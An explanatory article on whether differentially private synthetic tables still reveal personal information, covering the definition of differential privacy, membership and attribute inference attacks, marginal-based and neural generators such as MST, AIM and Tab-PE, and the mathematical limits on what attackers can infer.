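# Whether differentially private synthetic data still reveals personal information through the relationships it preserves

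## Synthetic tables, differential privacy and the attacks at issue

A synthetic table contains invented records that a computer program, called a generator or synthesizer, produces to resemble those in a real table. The program learns patterns from the real table, such as how income varies with age, and produces new rows that follow them. While it learns, a differentially private generator also adds enough random error to limit how much any one person's record can affect the output.

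According to Statistics Netherlands' *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, the statistician Donald Rubin formalised the idea of synthetic data in 1993 as a safer way to give the public access to records about individuals. Its appeal is mostly practical. In the typical case, as described by Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, a hospital or retailer holds a table that analysts want to use, but the law or its promises to customers prevent it from sharing the table. *Synthetic Data*, a guide from the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, reports that access to the original can require a burdensome approval process, while a synthetic copy often needs only a modest data-use agreement. LNDS, Luxembourg's national data service, worked on a synthetic census table so that researchers could explore and form hypotheses while they waited for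 the real one. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) report in *SoK* that statistical agencies, hospital systems and financial firms are evaluating synthetic release as a successor to older methods such as suppressing risky records.

Synthetic tables can reveal information about the people in the original data, although they are usually considered safe because their rows are artificial and belong to no one. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) attacked synthetic tables in *Synthetic Data* and found that at least some of the people in the originals were not protected. A synthetic table must resemble its source to be useful, but a close resemblance carries over information about the people in that source. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, accordingly warns in its guide *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* that the label "synthetic" does not by itself guarantee privacy.

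### A table of six people

The table below is an invented extract from a clinic's files, with the names already gone.

| Row | Age band | Sex | Postcode | Smoker | Lung disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–69 | F | 4410 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 60–69 | M | 4410 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 60–69 | F | 4410 | no | no |
| 4 | 30–39 | M | 4410 | no | no |
| 5 | 30–39 | F | 4420 | yes | no |
| 6 | 30–39 | M | 4420 | no | no |

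Each row is a record, the data of one person, and each column after the first is an attribute. Age band, sex and postcode are quasi-identifiers, which are attributes that a stranger can plausibly learn elsewhere, such as from a voter roll or a social media profile. Four of the six people have a unique combination of these three attributes, while rows 1 and 3 share the same one.

A marginal is a table of counts for one attribute or for several together. The one-way marginal for smoking is three yes and three no, and for lung disease it is two yes and four no. These separate counts don't show whether the two attributes are related. The two-way marginal shows that they are, since two of the three smokers have the disease and none of the three non-smokers does. Many generators capture such relationships by measuring a selection of joint counts with noise and building rows to match.

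Suppose the clinic publishes six invented rows that reproduce the joint counts, including the one for age, smoking and disease together. A landlord knows that a tenant is in her sixties and has seen her smoking. Every smoker in their sixties in the synthetic table has lung disease, so the landlord concludes that she has it too. The landlord is right, because she is row 1 of the original table, although no row in the published table is hers. With only six people in the original data, her own record supplied half the evidence for the pattern. With six hundred thousand, the pattern would look the same if she had never visited the clinic. Differential privacy distinguishes these cases because it limits how much any one person's record can affect what is published.

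### What differential privacy requires

Two exact counts or averages can reveal one person's data, even though each describes a group. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, give the example of a company whose 25 employees earn $500,000 on average. After it hires one more person, it updates the average to $505,000. Subtracting 25 × 500,000 from 26 × 505,000 gives the new employee's salary, $630,000. If the company had added random error to both averages before publishing them, the subtraction would return mostly error.

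Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced in 2006, makes the amount of protection measurable. Let M be a randomized algorithm that takes a table and returns an output, for instance a synthetic table. Call two tables D and D′ neighbouring if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they otherwise agree. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every neighbouring pair and every set S of possible outputs,

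Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome of the algorithm by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The condition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so this limit applies to both increases and decreases.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. At ε = 0 the output cannot depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless. At ε = 1, if δ is zero, adding one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7, so an outcome with a 10% chance without the record has a chance between 3.7% and 27% with it. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and the formula alone rules out very little.

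Practitioners set δ (delta) far below one divided by the number of records, because a larger δ would allow algorithms that expose people's records. For example, a program could pick one record at random from a table of N people and publish it in full. Each person has only a 1/N chance of being exposed, so the program satisfies differential privacy with δ of about 1/N, even though it exposes someone every time it runs.

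Some definitions count two tables as neighbours when they have the same number of rows and differ in the contents of one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so when δ is zero, a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes 2ε for replacing one. Two products that both advertise ε = 1 may therefore offer different protection. By the same arithmetic, the guarantee for a household of four is 4ε, as it is for one patient who appears in four rows if the algorithm treats each row as a separate person.

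A survey method that Warner proposed in 1965 illustrates the definition. Each respondent flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers the sensitive question truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A person with the trait therefore says yes three times in four, and a person without it says yes one time in four. Changing the truth about one respondent changes the probability of either answer by a factor of three, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. A single yes proves little, so a respondent can plausibly deny having the trait, but the interviewer can still estimate how many people have it. If 400 people in 1,000 have the trait, the interviewer can expect about 450 yes answers (300 from those who have it and 150 from those who don't) and can estimate from that total that about 400 people have the trait.

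Anything computed from a differentially private output alone keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. If g is any function of the output of M, then the result of g falls in a set S exactly when the output of M falls in the set of values that g sends into S, and the definition bounds the probability of every set. So once a generator has learned its patterns privately, it can produce a million rows, an analyst can train a predictive model on them, and an attacker can compare them with a voter roll. None of this weakens the guarantee as long as these later steps don't use the real table again. A second release that does use it weakens the combined guarantee. For example, one release at ε = 1 and another at ε = 2 have a combined guarantee of ε = 3.

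Differential privacy is a definition, as Dwork and Roth (2014) stress in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, and many algorithms can satisfy it for the same task, some far more accurately than others. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and several large technology companies use it too. Claims about it can go further than the mathematics supports. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. The definition doesn't support that promise because it only limits a change in probabilities. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), by Near, Darais and colleagues, to help organisations assess such claims.

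### Three attacks

Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, give two reasons to attack a generator that already has a proof of differential privacy. First, the proven privacy bound for neural-network generators assumes an adversary who sees every step of training, which is far more than most real attackers could do. Second, statistical offices and healthcare providers want evidence they can follow before they trust the method.

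**Linkage** combines a released table with outside information about named people through shared quasi-identifiers. Someone who knows that a man in his sixties from postcode 4410 attends the clinic can pick out row 2 and read his diagnosis. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, used linkage to identify the governor of Massachusetts's records. The state had released health insurance records without names but with sex, ZIP code and date of birth, and Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20. Fioretto and colleagues recount that six people on the roll had the governor's date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Linkage relies on real rows, so it works best on tables with only the names removed. A synthetic row that matches a real person's quasi-identifiers may contain attributes that belong to someone else or to no one.

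**Membership inference** means working out whether a given person's record was in the real table. If the six rows came from a lung clinic, an insurer who found that a client was among them would learn that the client had been a patient there. Golob and colleagues rank this attack as less consequential than guessing hidden values, since the attacker must already know what the record contains. That is true of a general census but not of a table of patients, where being listed is the sensitive fact. Dwork and Roth describe a case from genetics in which published averages of gene variants among people with a disease made it theoretically possible for an attacker who already had someone's genome to tell whether that person was in the disease group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by closing public access to such averages.

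**Attribute inference** means guessing a person's unknown attributes from their known ones and the released data, as the landlord did. In the standard method, which Stadler and colleagues used, the attacker trains a model on the synthetic table to predict the hidden column from the known columns, then applies it to the target's details. Golob and colleagues observe that statisticians do the same when they fill gaps in a medical dataset, and that any better method for filling gaps is also a better method of attack.

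Papers do not use these terms consistently. Stadler and colleagues say they test "linkability", but their attacker tries to detect membership. The attacker chooses a target, a referee flips a coin to decide whether the target's record goes into the real table, and the attacker guesses from the synthetic output whether it was included. Golob and colleagues use "reconstruction" and "attribute inference" interchangeably. Low "linkage" scores in two papers may therefore concern different dangers, so a reader has to check what each attacker was trying to guess.

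### Being in the data and resembling it

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (2011), Dwork gives the example of a study that finds smoking causes cancer, which leads to higher insurance premiums for Mary, a smoker. Her premiums rise whether or not she took part, so the harm comes from the finding rather than her participation. Differential privacy aims to prevent only harm caused by participation. A stricter standard would compare an attacker's beliefs about Mary before and after the release and count any improvement as a leak. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects that this standard turns every general discovery into a privacy violation.

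The dispute became concrete over the 2020 census. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. Predictions from differentially private census data were about as accurate as those from the 2010 data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Ten specialists, including Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that such a prediction reflects a statistical link between name, place and ethnicity, and that treating it as a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". They are right about what the guarantee covers, but that is less reassuring to a voter who would rather not have her ethnicity guessed. Dwork herself accepts in her parable that Mary pays more. Fioretto and colleagues class such effects as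 ethical harms of an inference, separate from the privacy harms of using someone's data.

So the question about any synthetic release has two parts:

1. Does the release expose someone because their record was used?
2. Does it expose them because it describes people like them?

Testers can answer both parts from attack results if they keep some people out of the real table. GovTech Singapore recommends setting aside such a control group before any evaluation starts. If an attack guesses lung disease correctly for 80 of 100 patients in the table and for 78 of 100 similar patients kept out of it, the two extra successes are the memorization gap, which bears on the first part. The other 78 are population inference, meaning correct guesses that would have been as likely without the person's record. Reporting only the 80 does not separate memorization from population inference.

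Whether a pattern reveals personal information depends on the size of the group it describes. A pattern among a hundred thousand smokers barely depends on any one person's record, but a pattern among three people with a rare disease in one postcode depends entirely on their three records. A generator with a small ε must blur the second pattern, even if it would be useful to a doctor.

The two exposures also need different remedies. Removing a person's record from the original table protects them against the first but not the second. Reducing the second requires publishing weaker relationships between variables, or none. The UK Statistics Authority's *Synthetic Data and Ethics* describes tables that preserve none, copying the original's layout but not the links between its variables. These tables carry less risk of disclosure, and researchers can use them to write code or plan a question,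 but not to answer one.

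## How differentially private generators learn and reproduce relationships

Most differentially private generators for tables follow the same three steps. They select some marginals, measure them by adding random noise to the counts, and generate new rows whose counts match the noisy ones. Only the first two steps use the real table. The third is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss. In *Winning the NIST Contest*, McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon (2021) present these steps as a template for other designers. Their own version won NIST's 2018 competition for private synthetic data.

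The recipe relies on marginals because counting every possible row would not be useful. The competition used 1940 census records with 98 columns, which allow about 5 × 10^205 different rows, and the practice file held about 661,000 people. Nearly every possible row would have a count of zero, and the noise added to those zeros would overwhelm the counts of real people. A marginal for two columns has far fewer cells, with more people in each. A generator can also measure a whole marginal for the same privacy budget as a single count, because each person falls into exactly one cell and adding or removing a record therefore changes only one count, by one.

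### The smoking table with noise added

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 people, of whom 200 smoke. Sixty of the smokers have lung disease, and so do 40 of the 800 others. The clinic counts smokers and non-smokers with and without the disease, and adds Laplace noise to each of the four counts. The noise is a random number, equally likely to be positive or negative, and its chance of being further than t from zero is e^(−t/b), where b is the scale. Nnona (2026), in *CoRTeC*, gives the standard rule for a table of counts, which is that noise of scale 1/ε satisfies ε-differential privacy. At ε = 1 the scale is 1, so each count is off by more than 3 about one time in 20, and by more than 5 about one time in 150.

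| Group | True count with disease | True count without | True rate | Noisy count with disease | Noisy count without | Noisy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 60 | 140 | 30% | 60.8 | 138.7 | 30.5% |
| Others | 40 | 760 | 5% | 39.4 | 762.1 | 4.9% |

The noise changes both rates only slightly, and other draws would probably not change them much more. There is a 97% chance that none of the four errors exceeds 5, in which case the smokers' rate must lie between 27.5% and 32.5% and the rate for the others between 4.4% and 5.6%. Anyone who reads the table learns that smokers at this clinic have lung disease about six times as often as the rest.

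Suppose the clinic also splits the same 1,000 people by age band, and only one smoker in their twenties has lung disease. Each person still falls in only one cell of the finer table, so the same noise gives the same guarantee. The true count in that cell is 1, and without the patient's record it would be 0. The clinic might publish 1.9 or −0.6 with or without the record, and no value is more than about 2.7 times as likely in one case as in the other.

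An attacker who sees only this count does best by guessing that the patient is there when the number exceeds 0.5. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, this guess is right about 70% of the time at ε = 1, against 50% for a coin flip, so the noise hides the patient fairly well, but not completely. The attacker would be right 52% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 99.7% of the time at ε = 10.

Real tables have more columns, which must share the budget. Fifteen columns form 105 pairs, and dividing ε = 1 evenly among them would mean Laplace noise of scale 105 on every count, which is more than the number of sick smokers. Newer generators mostly use Gaussian noise, which requires a small δ but only has to grow with the square root of the number of pairs measured. Even so, measuring all 105 pairs takes about ten times as much noise as measuring one, so a generator does better to measure only the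 pairs that matter. Finding those pairs also uses budget, because the answer depends on the real records.

### MST step by step

MST, short for maximum spanning tree, is the general version of the winning competition entry. The entry chose its marginals using a public file of Colorado records, which most organisations would not have, whereas MST chooses them from the private table. McKenna and colleagues split MST's privacy budget into three equal parts, measured in Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the definition that gives a tighter bound on the total privacy loss over many steps.

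MST uses the first third of the privacy budget to measure the one-way marginals, adding Gaussian noise to the counts for each column separately. It then merges every value whose noisy count is below three times the standard deviation of the noise into a catch-all category. A postcode with two patients will usually be merged this way. When MST generates the synthetic rows, it spreads the catch-all evenly over the merged values, so a rare postcode in the synthetic table carries almost no information about the people who live there.

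MST uses the second third of the privacy budget to choose the pairs. For each pair of columns, it estimates what the two-way marginal would be if the columns were unrelated, then adds up the absolute differences between the estimated and true counts. In the smoking example, 20% of people smoke and 10% have lung disease. If the two were unrelated, there would be 20 sick smokers, 180 healthy smokers, 80 sick non-smokers and 720 healthy non-smokers. Each true count differs from these by 40, so the pair scores 160, ignoring the noise in the one-way counts. A pair of unrelated columns scores close to zero.

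MST uses the scores to link the columns into a tree. At each step it considers only pairs that would join two groups of columns not yet connected, and adds one, until every column is connected. Fifteen columns need 14 links. Always taking the highest-scoring pair could expose someone whose record determined which pair that was, so MST uses the exponential mechanism, which picks a pair at random with probability proportional to e^(ε′q/2), where q is the pair's score and ε′ is the budget for that step. With ε′ = 0.1, a pair scoring 160 is about 150 times as likely to be picked as a pair scoring 60, but has almost the same chance as a pair scoring 158.

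This randomness does little harm on a large table. McKenna and colleagues compared trees on the competition's Arizona records by total mutual information, which measures how much one column reveals about another. The best possible tree scored 73.6. MST's trees scored 70.5 at ε = 0.3 and 73.1 at ε = 8, while a random tree scored 8.6.

MST uses the last third of its privacy budget to measure the chosen pairs with Gaussian noise, and doesn't touch the real table again. The noisy marginals will contradict one another and may contain negative counts. The program Private-PGM fixes this by searching for the distribution over whole rows whose marginals come closest to the noisy ones. The result is a graphical model, a compact description that stores the linked pairs and derives everything else from them. If several distributions fit equally well, Private-PGM takes the one with the most entropy, which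 adds no relationship beyond those the measurements require.

In an example with 1,000 census records, McKenna and colleagues fitted a model to two noisy marginals, one for sex and labour-force status and one for labour-force status and school attendance. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 turned a count of 23 women in the labour force into −21 and left the two marginals with different totals for people outside the labour force, 443 and 458. The fitted model raised the negative count to zero, set the total at 437 and was closer to the true counts on both marginals. A model like this can reproduce a relationship between variables that were not measured together only to the extent that the measured pairs imply it. For sex and school attendance, which were not measured together, it estimated that 219 women were in school, when the real number was 103.

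MST then generates the synthetic data one column at a time. It could start with smoking, fill in lung disease using the model's rates for smokers and non-smokers, and move along the tree to the next column. Drawing each value independently would add sampling error, so MST follows the model's counts as closely as whole numbers allow. In the census example, counts of 290.9, 436.9 and 254.6 became 291, 437 and 254 rows, while independent draws gave 262, 468 and 252.

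### Five other ways to choose marginals and build rows

**PrivBayes**, which is older than MST, builds a directed network. It assigns each column a few "parent" columns and measures how the column's values depend on the parents' values taken together. It can therefore record how lung disease varies with age, sex and smoking jointly, whereas MST would keep only pairs of columns. Cormode and colleagues explain that PrivBayes sets the maximum size of these combinations from the number of records, the number of columns and ε.

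PrivSyn selects a large set of overlapping one-way and two-way marginals at once, without using a graphical model. It starts from an initial table and repeatedly changes the rows until their counts agree with the noisy ones. Because it isn't limited to a tree, it can keep all three pairwise relationships among three columns. This can be wasteful when the columns are perfectly correlated, because PrivSyn measures all three pairs even though two contain all the information.

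**MWEM-PGM** avoids this waste by working in rounds. It begins with a model in which every possible row is equally likely. In each round it uses the exponential mechanism to pick a marginal that the current model gets badly wrong, measures that marginal with Gaussian noise and refits the model with Private-PGM. The user must choose the number of rounds in advance, and the best number depends on the privacy budget.

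**AIM**, the Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism, refines this loop. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, start with the one-way marginals and then spend 10% of each round's budget on choosing a marginal and 90% on measuring it. The analyst supplies a workload, which is a list of the marginals that matter most. AIM scores each candidate as

w × (current error − √(2/π) × σ × n),

where w reflects how much the candidate overlaps with the workload, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of cells. The subtracted term is the error that AIM would expect to remain after measuring.

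In the smoking table, a model that treats smoking and disease as unrelated has an error of 160. If σ is 10, measuring the four cells would leave an expected error of about 32, so the pair is well worth measuring. Measuring a marginal with 400 cells would leave an expected error of about 3,200. With 1,000 people the current error cannot exceed 2,000, so AIM will avoid that marginal. A larger ε permits a smaller σ, which can make marginals with many small cells worth measuring. AIM also halves σ whenever a round changes the model too little, so it doesn't need a preset number of rounds.

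**Private-GSD** differs mainly in how it builds rows. It takes noisy measurements of a set of marginals. It then fills several synthetic tables with random values, keeps the tables that best match the measurements, and makes new ones by changing some values and swapping parts between tables. It repeats this selection and modification for thousands of generations. It can be slow, but it does not need a graphical model that fits in memory.

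### Neural networks trained with DP-SGD

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, in many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, the direction of change that would reduce the network's errors. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) instead computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceed a fixed length, which limits how far one record can move the weights. It then adds Gaussian noise, scaled to that length, before changing the weights. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and the total over all steps determines ε.

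DP-CTGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained in competition. One generates rows, the other tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. CTGAN adapted GANs to tables that mix categories with numbers, and DP-CTGAN simplifies CTGAN and trains it with DP-SGD. Training doesn't specify which relationships to preserve, so the networks learn the link between smoking and lung disease only if it shows clearly enough through the noise that DP-SGD adds.

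Such training is difficult because the two networks can fall out of balance, so that the generator produces only a few kinds of row. Cormode and colleagues report that the noise makes this worse. A failed run still uses up the privacy budget. PATE-GAN avoids DP-SGD by training several "teacher" networks on the real data and releasing only noisy majority votes among them.

Diffusion models are a steadier alternative, since they learn to remove noise step by step and have no competing network. *Quantifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks for Tabular Generative Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called DP-TLDM. It uses DP-SGD to train a network that compresses each row into a short list of numbers, then trains a diffusion model on the compressed rows. Its synthetic tables resembled the originals 35% better on average than those from other neural generators with similar protection.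 The comparison included DP-CTGAN and a private diffusion model, but no differentially private generator based on marginals.

Other neural generators train on statistics that already contain noise rather than on real rows. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) distinguishes them from networks trained with DP-SGD. GEM is one such generator and works much like AIM, except that it uses a neural network instead of a graphical model.

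### Language models and Private Evolution

A language model can produce tables if each row is written out as text. The usual method is to take a model already trained on public text and continue training it on the private rows with DP-SGD. Nnona describes two such generators, DP-2Stage, which uses GPT-2, and DP-LLMTGen, which uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Both first learn the format from made-up tables, so that the privacy budget can be used to learn the content.

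CoRTeC, Nnona's method from November 2026, keeps the private rows away from the language model. It sorts people into groups, such as graduates who work forty hours a week, and publishes noisy counts for each group, including its size, how often the outcome of interest occurs, and the distribution of every column for each outcome. A program or an unmodified language model then writes rows to fit the counts, and a final step keeps the rows that fit best. In one run at a total ε of 2, the size of the forty-hour graduate group received only 0.04 of the budget, which meant Laplace noise of scale 25 on a published count of 762.

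Nnona tested CoRTeC on Adult, a table of US census records that researchers often use to predict income. Classifiers trained on the synthetic rows came within 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on a real sample of the same size. AUC measures how well a classifier separates high earners from the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This test did not use a language model. In control experiments, most of the usefulness came from the counts and the final selection, and a language model added what it could infer from the column names. If columns were named "smoker" and "lung disease", the model could therefore add a relationship between them that did not come from the clinic's patients. The privacy guarantee also does not cover the public text on which the language model was first trained.

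Private Evolution generates synthetic data without using marginals or training on private data. Its original form uses large pretrained models to propose images or text. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) introduced Tab-PE, a version for tables that makes its proposals with simple random changes. Tab-PE begins with rows of random values. For each real record, it finds the closest synthetic row and adds one to that row's score. It then adds Gaussian noise to all the scores, favours the rows that score highest, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process, usually for 15 to 20 rounds. Each real record changes one score by one in each round, so the noise can protect it as it protects a table of counts. The comparison uses all the columns at once, so Tab-PE can pick up patterns that no pair of columns would show.

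### How well relationships survive at ε near 1 and near 10

The 2018 competition allows a direct comparison at several privacy budgets. It used 1940 census records from Arizona and Vermont, with more than 200,000 people in each state. One test measured how far the synthetic marginals were from the real ones on 100 random sets of three columns, so lower scores are better. McKenna and colleagues later ran MST on the same test.

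| Generator | ε = 0.3 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPSyn (forerunner of PrivSyn) | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| PrivBayes | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| A competing team's GAN | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The GAN did far worse at ε = 8 than any marginal-based generator did at ε = 0.3. MST gained very little from the larger budget because it always measures one tree of column pairs, so extra budget reduces the noise on those pairs but adds no new ones.

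AIM makes better use of extra privacy budget. McKenna and colleagues tested it on six datasets at nine values of ε from 0.01 to 100, using every combination of three columns. Its error was on average 8.4 times lower than MST's and 2.6 times lower than that of an improved PrivBayes. But Tran and colleagues found that AIM took about 60 times as long to run at ε = 10 as at ε = 1, because it had budget for many more measurements. On a table of 305,000 fire-service records, AIM took nine hours at ε = 1. Allowing a model 16 times larger cut the error by only about 13% and took seven days.

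Later comparisons mostly agree. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each method the same data preparation and found AIM and PrivMRF the most accurate but slow. They left out GANs because of earlier poor results. PrivMRF, like AIM, chooses marginals in rounds and fits a graphical model. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that recent benchmarks consistently favour marginal-based generators over private GANs on tables. *PRISMA* (2026), which produces synthetic data from cars, uses AIM because it had come first in a benchmark. Golob and colleagues rate AIM above MST at the same ε.

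A larger ε does not reliably improve GANs. Cormode and colleagues cite experiments in which DP-CTGAN did no better as ε grew, while PATE-GAN improved only once ε passed about 3. In a benchmark of 12 generators on seven datasets, most of the GANs could not reproduce even one-way marginals, such as the number of smokers, which is a more basic failure than losing the link between smoking and disease. The evidence is more mixed for tables with very many columns, where PATE-GAN was sometimes competitive. Fewer systematic studies have compared the newest diffusion and language models with AIM.

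Tran and colleagues argue that the usual tests overstate how well marginal-based generators perform. On Adult and other popular datasets, classifiers that can use only simple relationships do almost as well as complex ones, typically within one percentage point. To test harder patterns, they made tables in which the label depends on whether an even or odd number of the other columns are positive, so no smaller set of columns reveals anything about the label. With five such columns at ε = 1, Tab-PE reached an AUC of 0.8, while every competing method did no better than guessing, even though Tran and colleagues let them measure marginals wide enough to cover the whole pattern.

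Real data with complicated patterns gave a similar ranking at ε = 1. On a dataset of artificial characters, classifiers trained on Tab-PE's rows were right 49% of the time, compared with 40% for Private-GSD, 23% for AIM and 81% for the real data. On a dataset of people's physical activities, the figures were 64% for Tab-PE, 60% for AIM and 78% for the real data. On the popular datasets, Tab-PE was about one point behind AIM, and it was also slightly less accurate on marginals of one to three columns. So for an ordinary table about people, the strongest methods at ε = 1 keep most of the relationships between two or three columns that a classifier would use. They preserve patterns that need five or more columns much less well.

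### What each design preserves on purpose

An attacker gains from knowing which relationships a generator protects from distortion, since those are the ones worth using.

| Generator | What it sets out to preserve | What guides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| MST | Each column's counts and one tree of pairs | Strength of each pair's relationship, with noise |
| PrivBayes | Each column's dependence on its parent columns | Strength of the dependence, with larger sets of parents at larger ε |
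| PrivSyn | Many overlapping pairs | Strength of each pair's relationship, with noise |
| MWEM-PGM | Marginals on the analyst's list | Errors in the current model |
| AIM | Marginals on the analyst's list, or smaller parts of them | Errors in the current model, relevance to the list and the noise level |
| Private-GSD | A set of marginals, pairs by default | The set it starts with |
| DP-CTGAN | No named relationship | Whatever the networks learn through the noise |
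| Tab-PE | Whole rows that lie close to many real ones | The measure of distance between rows |

The choices are random, but not very hard to predict. In *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data*, Golob, Pentyala and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker with similar data can predict them by running the same generator about 50 times and recording what it picks. If MST links age with income in 48 of those runs, it very probably linked them in the published table too. Prediction gets easier as ε grows, because noise has less influence on the choice. Golob and colleagues used these predictions to detect whose records were in the real table. Marginals that the publisher selects by hand are harder to predict, since trial runs with the default settings won't show them.

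Someone trying to guess a hidden attribute can use the same knowledge. In a table from MST, lung disease is directly linked to only a few columns, perhaps smoking and age. If an attacker knows both of these about a person, the postcode will add little, because it affects the prediction only through the columns between it and lung disease on the tree. AIM gives the publisher more control. McKenna and colleagues tested workloads of every three-way marginal that includes one target column, such as income. A clinic that chose lung disease as its target would get a table especially useful for predicting it from pairs of other columns, including pairs that a landlord could observe.

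## What the mathematics guarantees about inference, and what it does not

A landlord reading a differentially private synthetic table might learn about a tenant from the effect of her own record on the table, or from patterns that other people's records would show without hers. Differential privacy puts a numerical limit on the effect of her record but not on what the landlord can infer from those patterns, and people still disagree about whether it should limit those inferences too.

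### How well an attacker can detect membership

The limit on membership inference follows from the definition in a few lines. Suppose an attacker knows a patient's full record, sees the published output, and has to decide whether the record was in the table. Any method of deciding amounts to answering "in" for some set S of possible outputs and "out" for all the others. Let α be the chance of answering "in" when the record was out, and β the chance of answering "out" when it was in. Applying the definition once to S and once to the outputs outside S gives

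1 − β ≤ e^ε × α + δ

1 − α ≤ e^ε × β + δ

Hafner and Sun start from an equivalent pair of limits. Adding the two lines and rearranging shows that α + β is at least 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), so the attacker cannot make both kinds of error rare at once. If the record was as likely to be in as out, the attacker is wrong with probability (α + β)/2, and therefore

accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε).

When δ is tiny, this limit is almost exactly e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1. Some methods reach the limit, such as Warner's coin-flipping survey. There e^ε is 3, so the limit is 75%, and an interviewer reaches it by believing every answer when half the respondents have the trait. Others stay below it, like the single noisy count at ε = 1, which let an attacker guess right about 70% of the time.

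An attacker usually starts with worse than even odds. If the clinic treats one in a hundred residents of a town, an attacker who knows only that a woman lives there starts with a 1% belief that she is a patient. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the odds that she is a patient by the ratio of the output's probability with her record to its probability without it. When δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε, so at ε = 1, odds of 1 to 99 rise to at most 2.7 to 99, a belief of 2.7%.

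| ε | Highest possible accuracy, starting from even odds | Highest possible belief in membership, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

Accuracy is a poor measure in the 1% case, because an attacker who ignores the release and always answers "out" is right 99% of the time. No attack on the release can beat that score unless e^ε exceeds 99, which requires an ε above about 4.6.

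### Why a large ε promises little on paper

The ceiling at ε = 10 is close to certainty, but an attacker may still fail. It has to hold for every pair of neighbouring tables and every attacker, including one who knows the algorithm and all the other records, and most releases and attackers fall well short of that worst case. In *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview published by SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro point to tests in which releases with ε as high as 100 often withstood practical attacks. Such tests cover only the attacks that someone thought to try, so they don't replace a proof.

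One problem is that a single ε summarizes the noise only crudely. Suppose the clinic publishes one count with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The release satisfies differential privacy with ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, so the general formula gives a ceiling of 99.995% on the attacker's accuracy. The attacker has to decide whether the published number came from a bell curve centred on one count or from the same curve centred on the next count up. But the best method, which is to pick the nearer centre, is right 84% of the time. The general formula gives a higher figure because it has to allow for algorithms whose outputs are nearly always revealing, whereas Gaussian noise rarely produces strongly revealing outputs.

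f-differential privacy describes the whole trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses. For each false-alarm rate α, a function f(α) gives the lowest miss rate that any attacker could achieve. Every pair of ε and δ corresponds to one such function, but the exact function for a particular algorithm often gives a much stronger guarantee.

### Limits on guessing attributes and reconstructing records

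Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use this function to limit several attacks with one formula. The attacks are guessing a hidden attribute, reconstructing a record, and singling out a person with a description that fits nobody else in the table. Their attacker knows the algorithm and every record except the target's, and has some idea of how likely each possible value of the missing record is. The baseline is the success rate of the attacker's best guess before seeing the release. After the release,

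success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The reasoning is similar to the membership argument. If the algorithm runs without the target's record, its output does not depend on that record, so a guess based on the output succeeds no more often than the baseline. Adding the record can raise the probability of any event, including a correct guess, only as much as f allows.

Suppose a patient's postcode is missing and could equally well be any of 10,000, so the baseline is 0.01%. If a publisher knows only that ε = 10, the formula caps the attacker's success rate at 99.995%. The exact function for the Gaussian noise in the clinic's count caps it at about 4%. The baseline matters as much as the noise. An attacker who knows the patient's district and has only ten postcodes to choose from starts at 10%, and the cap for the same noise rises to 76%. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a publisher could make a release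 look safer than it is by assuming an attacker who knows too little.

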